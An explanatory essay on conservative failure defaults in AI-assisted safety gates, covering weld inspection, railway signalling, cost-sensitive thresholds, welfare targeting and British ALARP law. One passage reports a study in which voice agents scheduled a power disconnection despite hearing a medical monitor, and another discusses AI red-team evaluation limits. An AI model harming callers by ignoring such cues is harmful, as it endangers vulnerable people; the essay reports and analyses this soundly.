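# Conservative failure defaults in AI-assisted safety decisions

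## What a conservative failure default is

A conservative failure default is a rule, set in advance, that the more restrictive outcome applies when a system fails or is unsure. A railway signal that turns red when its wiring breaks follows such a rule, as does a computer that refuses a login it cannot verify. Engineers have built machines this way for more than a century. The idea now matters wherever an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps decide whether something dangerous may go ahead, because some of the system's outputs will be wrong and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens when they are.

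### One weld, pass or hold

A crack in a pressure vessel's weld can grow until the vessel leaks or bursts, so inspectors on safety-critical projects look for flaws inside the metal using X-ray or gamma-ray images, called radiographs. Reading one carefully can take minutes, and a large project has many. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) ask when a neural network should do some of that reading. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British standard for how far a risk must be reduced.) Their network classifies each image as no anomaly, porosity (small gas holes), cracking, or lack of penetration, where the weld metal has not reached through the joint. They compare three arrangements: an inspector reads every image, the network decides alone, or the network reads every image and an inspector rechecks any weld in which it has found cracking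 or lack of penetration.

The shared arrangement has a *gate*, the check that lets a case proceed or restricts it, and a *fallback*, which handles the restricted cases and here is the inspector. The gate can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful permission* occurs when the network labels a cracked weld as sound and the weld goes into service. A *wrongful restriction* occurs when it labels a sound weld as cracked, so an inspector spends time on good metal and the work waits. While a weld waits, it needs a *safe state*, a condition the system can enter and remain in without serious harm to anyone. This is easy on a construction site, where an empty vessel can stand in the yard for a week. In a plant that is already running, holding a weld may mean shutting something down, and a safe state is harder to find.

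A gate that held every weld would never wrongly permit one. It would also make the network pointless, because *coverage*, the share of cases the gate lets the AI handle, would be zero. Any useful gate lets some cases through and so carries some risk of wrongly permitting one.

The shared arrangement is only partly conservative. It calls in the inspector when the network classifies a weld as seriously damaged, but if the network misses a crack and classifies the weld as sound, no inspector looks at it. A conservative failure default would also hold a weld when the image is too dark to read, the software has crashed, or the network rates two classes as almost equally likely. These additions would help with failures that leave some sign, but not with cases where the network is confident and wrong. To catch more of those errors, the designers have to change the criteria for passing, for instance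 by requiring much stronger evidence to classify a weld as sound than to classify it as cracked.

The fallback can also be wrong. Di Francesco and colleagues assume an inspector who never errs, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, because they wanted the hardest benchmark for the network to beat. Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, describe a case from a French nuclear plant. (NDT, or non-destructive testing, means looking inside a part without cutting it open.) Inspectors radiographed one valve weld three times, and five qualified people made six readings of the films. None of them recorded a crack. In 2016, thirteen months after the last inspection, plant staff traced a leak to a jet of steam at that weld. A rereading of the old films then revealed a 70-millimetre mark along the edge of the weld root.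 The inspectors had given wrongful permission several times, without any AI involved.

### Signals that fail to red

Railway signalling is the classic example of the design, and Hidden (1989) explains it in *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident*. Engineers divide the line into sections and put a signal at the start of each. An electric current runs through the rails of the section and holds a relay, an electrically operated switch, closed. While the relay is closed, the signal can show green or yellow. When a train enters, its wheels short out the circuit, the relay loses its current and opens, and the signal turns red.

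A broken wire or a dead battery cuts the current just as a train does. The signal shows green only if every part of the circuit works, and it turns red whenever the current stops. Railway engineers call this kind of breakdown a *right-side failure*. It stops trains unnecessarily and makes passengers late. A *wrong-side failure* leaves the signal at green or yellow when it should be red. In the terms used for the weld, a right-side failure is a wrongful restriction, and a wrong-side failure can become a wrongful permission.

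On the morning of 12 December 1988, a signal just south of Clapham Junction, in London, failed on the wrong side, meaning in an unsafe state. Technicians altering the signalling had disconnected an old wire at only one end instead of removing it, and the loose end touched its former terminal. When a passenger train stood in the section ahead of the signal, its wheels shorted out the track circuit as intended, but current from the old wire bypassed the relay and kept the signal from turning red. The driver of the next train, who had passed only favourable signals, came round a curve and saw the first train too late to stop. The collision threw his train against a third coming the other way. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. Hidden, the barrister who led the inquiry, said this kind of failure contradicted "the whole philosophy" of fail-safe signalling.

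The circuit defaulted to red when it lost current, but the fault at Clapham added current. A default is guaranteed to cover only the failures its designers had in mind. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) defines a system as fail-safe only for a particular combination of faults, and a single uncovered combination means the system as a whole can't be called fail-safe. Similarly, a gate that holds cases when an AI model crashes may not hold them when the model runs smoothly on images unlike any in its training data.

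### The same rule in computer security

Computer security got its own version from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper on keeping users of a shared computer out of each other's files. One of its eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should list the people who may have access instead of those who may not, so that anyone left off the list stays out.

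Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice, not on wrongful access doing more harm than wrongful refusal. An error in a list of permissions tends to make the system refuse someone it should admit, which people soon notice, whereas an error in a list of exclusions tends to make it admit someone it should refuse, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The point applies fairly well to welds. An inspector who examines a held weld and finds it sound learns something about the network. Nobody examines a passed weld until the next inspection, or until it leaks. So a restrictive default produces evidence of its own mistakes, provided someone re-examines what the gate has stopped. If nobody does, wrongful restrictions can stay as hidden as wrongful permissions, and this argument for restriction no longer holds. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves say their principles are not absolute rules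 and "serve best as warnings".

### Four ways to fail

People now use "fail-safe" loosely. In a review of the automotive literature, Stolte and colleagues found many papers that used the term without defining it and others whose definitions conflicted. Four terms need to be distinguished.

- **Fail-safe:** the system stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. The railway signal at red is the standard case.
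- **Fail-closed:** the system refuses passage or access when it fails. A login server that loses its list of users, and therefore admits nobody, fails closed.
- **Fail-open:** the system allows passage or access when it fails. An electric lock on an escape route that releases when the power goes out fails open.
- **Fail-operational:** the system carries on at full performance despite the fault. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors, where one motor goes dead and the other can supply all the force the car needs. (If the second motor can supply only part of it, the car has lost some function in a planned way, which is a form of graceful degradation.)

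Fail-closed and fail-safe are easy to confuse because they usually coincide for stored information. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. Keeping the door closed to people outside is safe because it stops thieves, but keeping it closed to customers inside would be dangerous in a fire.

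Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, takes the objection further. He argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed people use computers to get information, so denying Alice a file does no harm because she keeps whatever she had before. But when software runs heaters and aircraft, denying access can leave a person unable to control a malfunctioning machine. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut building heaters off from the internet. The heaters rebooted repeatedly without restoring the connection, and the heating eventually went off for a freezing week. Massacci adds that a US government catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but offers no method for choosing.

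A conservative failure default picks the more *restrictive* outcome, which is not necessarily the safer one. Whoever adopts the default has to argue that it is safer in the setting at hand. Stolte and colleagues similarly observe that one can judge whether a state is safe only by also looking at the neighbouring systems. A driverless car that pulls over after a fault may be safe in itself, but the traffic around it still has to adapt.

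### Errors about cases and errors of governance

Whether a weld is cracked is a question about one case, while how much checking the network needs is a question of governance. An organisation can get the governance wrong even if the network gets most welds right. In the weld study, the governance decision is the choice among the three arrangements. A firm errs toward permission if it lets an unreliable network decide alone, and toward restriction if it keeps inspectors on every image long after the network has earned some trust. Di Francesco and colleagues recognise that too much optimism about a complex model raises the risk of catastrophic failure, and that too much pessimism blocks advances that could benefit society.

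A misjudgement about oversight affects every weld handled under that arrangement, not just one, as an error in a single case would. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes that developers and auditors first assess how critical an AI system is and what harm it could do, then use that assessment to guide their safety techniques. This order is sensible, but it means that a mistake in the first step affects every later step.

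Clapham involved both kinds of error. A signal stayed at "proceed" while the section was occupied, which was an error about a case. The railway also did too little to catch bad wiring, which was an error of governance. Hidden's report treats the testing of the new work as the failure of "the last defence", and The Herald reported its finding that British Rail had let working practices and supervision slip to "unacceptable and dangerous standards". The circuit had a default for a broken wire, but nothing comparable took effect when supervision weakened, and the trains kept running. A conservative default in governance would, for example, keep a newly wired signal out of use until an independent tester had signed for it. Such arrangements also decay. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), noted similarities to Clapham and raised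 concern that the industry was forgetting its lessons.

The two levels can also err in opposite directions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The country's data protection agency concluded that a risk classification system had played a part. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. For each family this was a wrongful restriction, yet oversight of the system was lax. On Dobbe's account, its designers built in no safeguards and did not consider what a false accusation would do to a household. Calling such a regime "cautious" is therefore misleading unless we specify which level we mean.

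More care would reduce both kinds of error but is unlikely to remove either. Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Dobbe argues that people should expect AI models to fail and should therefore focus their scrutiny on the measures that take over when they do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Traditional engineering of critical computer systems requires a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, so they would surround the AI with simpler, better understood systems that guard against its mistakes. Such a guard is itself a gate that can wrongly permit or wrongly restrict, and somebody still has to decide how much guarding is enough.

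If errors at either level cannot be eliminated, which way should they fall, and at what cost?

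## The argument from unequal harms

Holding a sound weld delays a project by some hours, while passing a cracked one can kill people. If inspectors and networks will make both mistakes anyway, a designer can at least accept holding more sound welds in order to pass fewer cracked ones. This argument is probably right for welds in a construction yard, but it rests on assumptions that are true there and may be false elsewhere, so it helps to state them.

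### Six premises

1. Some errors are unavoidable.
2. Wrongful permission does more harm than wrongful restriction.
3. The restricted state is safe.
4. The fallback does no worse than the AI would have done.
5. Restriction does not wear out the safeguard.
6. The sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate to the risk averted.

If all six hold, whoever sets the gate should make it err toward restriction.

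Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that everyone makes mistakes. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the philosopher Douglas (2000) points out that moving a given test's cut-off cannot reduce both kinds of error. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. With a strict standard of statistical significance, toxicologists raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and with a lax standard the reverse happens. A bigger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Once the budget for better tests runs out, someone still has to choose the balance between false alarms and missed effects.

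Premise 2 would mostly cover premises 3, 4 and 5 if people counted every consequence of stopping a case as part of the harm of stopping it. They are listed separately because it is easy to count only the delay. A stopped machine may be in somebody's way, the person who takes over may be out of practice, and reviewers with too many doubtful cases may start approving them without proper review. These problems also affect cases the gate was right to stop. A network that correctly flags a cracked weld achieves nothing if the inspector then misreads the film, as the inspectors at the French nuclear plant did.

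Premise 6 comes from ALARP, which lets people refuse a safety measure only if its cost is more than a certain multiple of its benefit. This multiple is called the disproportion factor.

### The threshold

The comparison in premise 2 can be turned into a rule for single cases. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, L the harm of wrongful permission and B the cost of wrongful restriction. Permitting the case has an expected harm of pL. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because the cost arises only if the case was harmless. The gate should therefore restrict when

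pL > (1 − p)B.

Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + L) > B, so the gate should restrict when

p > B / (B + L).

If a wrongful permission is 99 times as bad as a wrongful restriction, L = 99B and the threshold is B/(100B), or 1%. A gate that follows this rule will hold a weld that is 98% likely to be sound.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Elkan (2001) derived a general version of the formula and remarked that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Even with the same fraud detector, the bank therefore needs a different cut-off for each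 size of payment. It should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%.

Many classifiers use a 50% cut-off instead. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this as a convention that is well justified when the two errors are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified. Using a 50% cut-off for welds would mean treating a crack in service as no worse than a needless recheck.

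Medical researchers also use the formula in reverse, to work out how someone weighs the two harms from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that if a man would have a biopsy if and only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors do not have to agree on the ratio. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of which heart patients should go straight to an invasive scan, gives results for thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, one missed patient counts as much as 19 needless referrals, and at 30%, as much as about two.

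One easy mistake with the formula is to assume that restriction removes all the harm from a dangerous case. If the fallback catches half of the dangerous cases it receives, restricting prevents only half of L, and with L = 99B the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%, so a poor fallback weakens the case for using it. Another is to measure gains and losses from different starting points, a mistake Elkan found in a cost table published with a well-known set of German loan applications. A firm that records a passed weld as an hour gained and a held weld as an hour lost counts the same hour twice, which doubles B.

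### When danger is rare

Even with an accurate gate, most of the cases stopped are harmless if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a gate stops 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million cases, it would do the following:

| Share of cases that are dangerous | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases stopped | Harmless cases stopped per dangerous one caught |
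|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 49,995 | 526 |

With L = 99B, catching one dangerous case is worth stopping up to 99 harmless ones. The gate is therefore worth having when one case in 1,000 is dangerous. When only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the organisation would do better to let everything through than to keep the gate at this setting, even though the gate is just as accurate. Raising the cut-off might make the gate worth having again, but it would then miss more dangerous cases.

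A gate with an acceptable average can also stop cases it should let through. A gate that stops 53 harmless cases for each dangerous one may be stopping one group in which only one case in 500 is dangerous. Letting that group through would improve the result, so the threshold applies to each case, not to the gate's overall record.

All of this depends on p being right for the cases the gate handles. Developers often train a classifier on a set with a far higher share of dangerous examples than occurs in practice, because otherwise it would have too few to learn from. Its scores then reflect the training mix. Elkan proved how to correct them, provided that only the proportions differ and the dangerous cases look the same in both places. The correction is simplest in odds. Suppose a network trained on images of which half show cracks gives a weld a 90% chance of being cracked, or odds of 9 to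 1. If only one weld in 1,000 on the project is cracked, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a chance of about 0.9%, so the weld should pass under the 1% rule.

A team that skipped the correction and held every weld with a score above 1% would hold welds that had about a one in 100,000 real chance of being cracked. It would be applying a loss ratio a thousand times larger than the one it had chosen, though it might call this caution.

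### When refusal is the dangerous error

Premise 2 fits pressure vessels well. It fits worse when the thing at the gate is a person who needs something.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice agents on calls in which a sound should change the agent's action while the words stay the same. In one call to an electricity company's automated agent, the caller agrees to have the supply disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The cautious response is to put a hold on the disconnection, as rules for utilities require. All four leading agents recognised the monitor when asked about it, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. Across all the calls that needed protection, the 28 agents carried out the routine request 41% of the time, and they overreacted on 12% of the calls that needed no protection.

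The rule "when in doubt, do not act" protects the caller in this case, because restraining the agent keeps their power on. The same rule would harm a household if the agent paid out welfare benefits, because restraining it would leave them without money. A conservative default therefore has to specify who it restricts.

The formula still works when the harms are reversed. Let p be the probability that an applicant is not entitled to a benefit, L the cost of a wrongful payment, and B the harm of a wrongful refusal. If B is four times L, the threshold for refusal is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, so the office should pay anyone with more than a 20% chance of being entitled.

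Humanitarian aid schemes often make the dangerous error. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) reviews figures on exclusion error, the share of eligible households that a scheme misses. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households, and in a rural evaluation it missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. Removing the AI would not obviously have helped them. The government's options for choosing by area would have missed between 55% and 67%. A method based on detailed household data would have missed about 37%, but it needed a register that Togo did not have. Each of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries missed at least 44% of eligible households.

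Nowak responds with a rule that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This adds a third outcome, referral, in which the system passes a doubtful case to a person to decide. Let R be the harm of a referral, and assume for now that the person decides correctly. The system should refuse on its own only if the expected harm of refusing, (1 − p)B, is smaller than R. If a wrongful refusal is 1,000 times as bad as taking up a caseworker's time, the system would have to be more than 99.9% sure that refusing is correct. Error rates like those in Togo suggest that no current method of targeting aid comes close to that level of certainty, so a flat ban on automatic refusal is a reasonable way to apply the formula. Nobody yet knows how the rule would work in Nowak's own system, which has learned only from a synthetic population.

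The ban also does less than it appears to when money is short. A household ranked below the point where the budget runs out is effectively refused. And because the budget fixes how many households get help, each one wrongly included takes a place from one wrongly left out. Only a better ranking or more money can fix that, because moving the threshold doesn't change who gets help before the budget runs out.

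Canada's immigration department (IRCC) follows a similar one-way rule. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool for visitor extension applications approves eligibility in the most routine cases and sends all the others to officers. It neither refuses applications nor recommends refusal, and officers do all the security checks. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes the same arrangement for applications from spouses and partners. However, New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026) reports on a study that found that automated sorting shapes outcomes well before an officer signs a refusal. An officer who knows that the tool approves the easy files may expect problems in the others.

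Avola, a Dutch benefits tool, raises the same worry from the other side. It is a set of coded legal rules that helps a city's caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare, though the caseworker makes the final decision. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined Avola with a safety engineering method that begins by naming the losses to prevent. The first loss they listed was the denial of benefits. This could happen if a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, Avola wrongly finds the person ineligible, and the caseworker accepts the result, believing that the tool simply applies the law. A legal adviser who took part in the study suggested that caseworkers might also be short of time and have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing.

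This sequence is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. But they found that the city did not track Avola's error rates. The city's official assessment said errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without error rates, the city cannot tell which way Avola errs, and therefore cannot tell whether it is cautious in the sense that matters to applicants.

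### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known general argument for erring toward restriction. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes several versions, from weak to strong. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage on the grounds that full scientific certainty is lacking. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

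The principle is most persuasive when the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible and nobody knows its probability. If L is a million times B, then under the formula, restriction is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above about one in a million, and hardly anyone can show that a new technology's risk is below that. A regulator can also lift a ban on something harmless when better evidence arrives, but may be unable to restore a fishery destroyed by something they permitted. Sunstein accepts part of this argument, agreeing that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention" and a lot of money.

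Better testing does not always supply the missing probability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the loss-ratio rule to the release of an AI model, assuming that an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. At that ratio, a developer should hold the model back until the odds that it is unsafe fall below 1 to 100. Suppose that "unsafe" means giving harmful answers to 1% of test prompts, "acceptable" means half that rate, and evaluators start at even odds between the two. By Kaur's formula, about 900 prompts in a row without a harmful answer would be enough. If the two rates were one in 100,000 and half of that, the run would need about 920,000 prompts, some nine times what Kaur treats as the practical limit. A test that better distinguished unsafe models from acceptable ones would help more than a longer test. If it made an unsafe model misbehave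 nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten, three clean attempts would be enough. Without such a test, a developer cannot rule out a rare harm, and a default meant to last until there is enough evidence becomes a permanent ban.

Sunstein objects that bans and other precautions against one danger can increase another. He argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids regulation for the same reason that it requires it. Long trials for new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who will die waiting for them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water might save from five to more than a hundred lives a year, but the expense could close small water companies and send their customers to private wells with more arsenic in them. Sunstein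 thinks people believe that the principle guides them because they look at only one of the dangers. They feel losses from a new activity more keenly than benefits they never receive, and they overlook regulation's effects on the rest of the system.

The drug example also weakens the argument from irreversibility. Lifting the ban on the medicine later would not bring back the patients who died waiting for it.

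Defenders of precaution can fairly reply that Sunstein himself calls the weaker versions of the principle sensible. These include a European Commission version under which authorities act on significant risks when the costs are not excessive or grossly disproportionate. Premise 6 uses nearly the same words, so the six-premise argument is closer to the versions he accepts than to those he attacks. He also grants that the principle can push governments to address neglected risks, and he cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which they acted too slowly.

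Another reply is that the dangers on the two sides are often unequal. An empty vessel waiting in a yard creates no risk comparable to a burst one, so the precautionary principle gives a clear answer there. With nuclear power and coal, catastrophe is possible on both sides, and the principle gives no answer until the risks are compared. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes Sunstein's main demand, that regulators look at both sides. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are a way of doing so. If the restricted state is safe, the fallback is as good as the AI and the reviewers can keep up, then restriction has not created a serious new danger and his objection loses most of its force. If any of those premises fails, his objection still applies.

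### Who decides how bad each error is

The formula does not set the value of L or B. Measurement can establish how often welds leak and what an inspector's hour costs, but how many hours of delay a life is worth is an ethical question.

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) makes the point about science in general. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

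One objection is that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of, say, 3% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. This reply is not quite convincing, since publishing a number and acting on it have different consequences. An AI gate seems to separate the two, because the network supplies the probability p and a manager or regulator sets the threshold.

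Douglas gives a better reason to doubt the separation. Much of the debate about dioxins relied on one set of slides of rat livers from a 1978 study at Dow Chemical. Specialists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and their tumour counts differed each time. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its regulation afterwards. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancer, the more dangerous dioxins look, so the value judgement comes before anyone calculates a probability. Somebody also has to label the radiographs used to train a weld network and decide whether a faint line is a crack. If the labellers lean toward "crack", the network's p already includes some caution, and a low threshold adds more, perhaps without the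 manager knowing.

Police in Durham, England, chose fairly openly which kind of error to avoid most. Aycliffe Today reports that, until September 2020, the force used a tool called HART, which forecast whether a person in custody would go on to commit serious offences. "Not all errors are equal," said Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. The worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. After consulting the police, the designers built a system they described as 98% accurate at avoiding that error, though its overall accuracy was about 63%.

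Some of the harm fell on suspects. A forecast of moderate risk could make a person eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution, so someone wrongly forecast as high risk could lose that chance. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) used HART as the case study for a checklist on police algorithms. One of its questions for forces is how they would justify a precautionary approach to false negatives.

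## What ALARP requires

Premise 6 comes from the test behind ALARP, which British judges and regulators have used since 1949 to decide how much delay or expense a life is worth. The test favors restriction as long as restriction requires only money, time or trouble, but it can favor less restriction when restriction puts people in danger.

### The death of Joseph Edwards

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay without timber supports. It hid a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, in this case a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been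 reasonably practicable to prevent the breach.

The National Coal Board, which owned the mine, argued that nothing about the wall had suggested a defect. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Board could have worked out which roadways needed support, rather than propping all of them or none, and it had not done so.

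The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still treats Edwards as the key case. Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales. The owner puts the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. If the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", the owner has met the duty. The owner must weigh the two before any accident happens. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

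HSE bases its guidance to inspectors on these sentences. A firm's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a struggling company owes the same precautions as a rich one. When several options pass the test, the firm must take the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as good. HSE also wants firms to assess a hazard place by place, because a measure that costs too much across a whole system may still be reasonable where the risk is high or the work is cheap. The Board wrongly treated all its roadways as one decision, and a gate that holds either every weld or none has the same flaw.

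### Who has to prove it

Parliament made the duty general in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP, but prosecutors must use the statute's wording. If a case depends on reasonable practicability, section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did.

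Placing this burden on the defendant is unusual in criminal law. Hansard's *Health and safety breaches (proof)* (1975) records that an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move it to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable, because their duty required it. Courts later disagreed about the burden until the Court of Appeal decided *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in 2002. A law firm's note, CMS's *Health and Safety Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, says that decision appears to have settled the matter. The section remains in force. A prosecutor does not need to show that anyone was injured, because the Court of Appeal held in 1993, in a case against the Science Museum, that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger.

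The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a firm stops rechecking some of its welds because it believes cracks are rare, and a prosecutor argues that it should have continued. If nobody knows how common cracks were, the firm will struggle to defend itself, because it must show that the cost of the rechecks would have far outweighed their benefit. It would have had nothing to prove if it had kept rechecking. Missing evidence therefore favours restriction, much as a high value of L does. The firm can still win without knowing the exact crack rate if it can show that the rechecks would have been grossly disproportionate even at the highest plausible rate.

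But section 40 applies equally to harm from stopping and harm from continuing. If a firm's automatic shutdown injures someone, the firm must also prove that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent that injury.

### Tolerable and intolerable risks

The court in Edwards gave no numbers. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) uses numerical limits to divide risks into three regions. Risks above a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, are unacceptable, and HSE would not normally allow them whatever the benefits. Risks below 1 in a million per year for either group are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable if the duty holder (whoever owes the legal duty) keeps them ALARP. For accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once, HSE proposed a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for a single major industrial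 activity.

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guidance for its inspectors, states that the ALARP duty applies to risks of any size, not only those in the middle region. A plant can still be unacceptably dangerous after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and a risk of one in ten million can breach the duty if a cheap measure would remove it. Regulators use the regions mainly to decide where to focus their effort.

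In practice the boundaries may do more than that. John Fingleton led a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation, and Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, traces one of ONR's radiation objectives back to the one-in-a-million figure. The standard model assumes that each millisievert of radiation, a unit of dose, adds 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of fatal cancer. A chance of one in a million is 0.0001%, so the matching dose is

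0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR uses the 0.02 millisievert figure as the level below which its inspectors need not press for improvements, so defenders of the system say it is only a guide. Fingleton replies that companies and inspectors treat it as a target, and that companies pay to reach it.

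HSE said in its *Guidelines for HSE inspectors*, updated in June 2025, that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines and had moved the old text to the National Archives. It plans to republish the three regions without changing their principles.

### A measure that costs more than it saves

Suppose a safety measure costs £300,000 and averts harm valued at £200,000. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs society £100,000 more than it gains. Under ALARP, the duty holder has to compare the ratio of cost to benefit, here 1.5, with the disproportion factor, D. If D is 3, the duty holder must adopt the measure, and would have to at any cost up to £600,000.

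The factor of 3 is one of HSE's rules of thumb, which come from evidence it gave to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987. The factors are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE says that it has no algorithm for D and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance. ONR repeated these factors in October 2025, so they are current at least for nuclear sites. Fingleton describes the practice at nuclear sites as a sliding scale, with a factor of 10 for a plant at the upper limit of tolerable risk and 1 for a plant that has reached the broadly acceptable level.

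To calculate a measure's benefit, the duty holder needs a monetary value for preventing a death. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, last updated in July 2024, still uses £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, doubled for cancer. At that value, £200,000 of harm is equivalent to roughly a 15% chance of one death over the life of the measure. With D at 3, the duty holder must spend up to about £4 million for each death it expects to avert. The 2003 figure is too low by HSE's own method, which raises the value each year in line with income per head. A comparison in Fingleton's review implies that the Treasury now uses about £2 million.

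HSE works through a larger case. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put its chance at 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The deaths contribute

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684,

and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely even for consequences this bad, so the most the company might have to spend to eliminate the explosion is about £93,000. This is a surprisingly small sum for an accident that would kill 20 people. It depends almost entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about £930,000.

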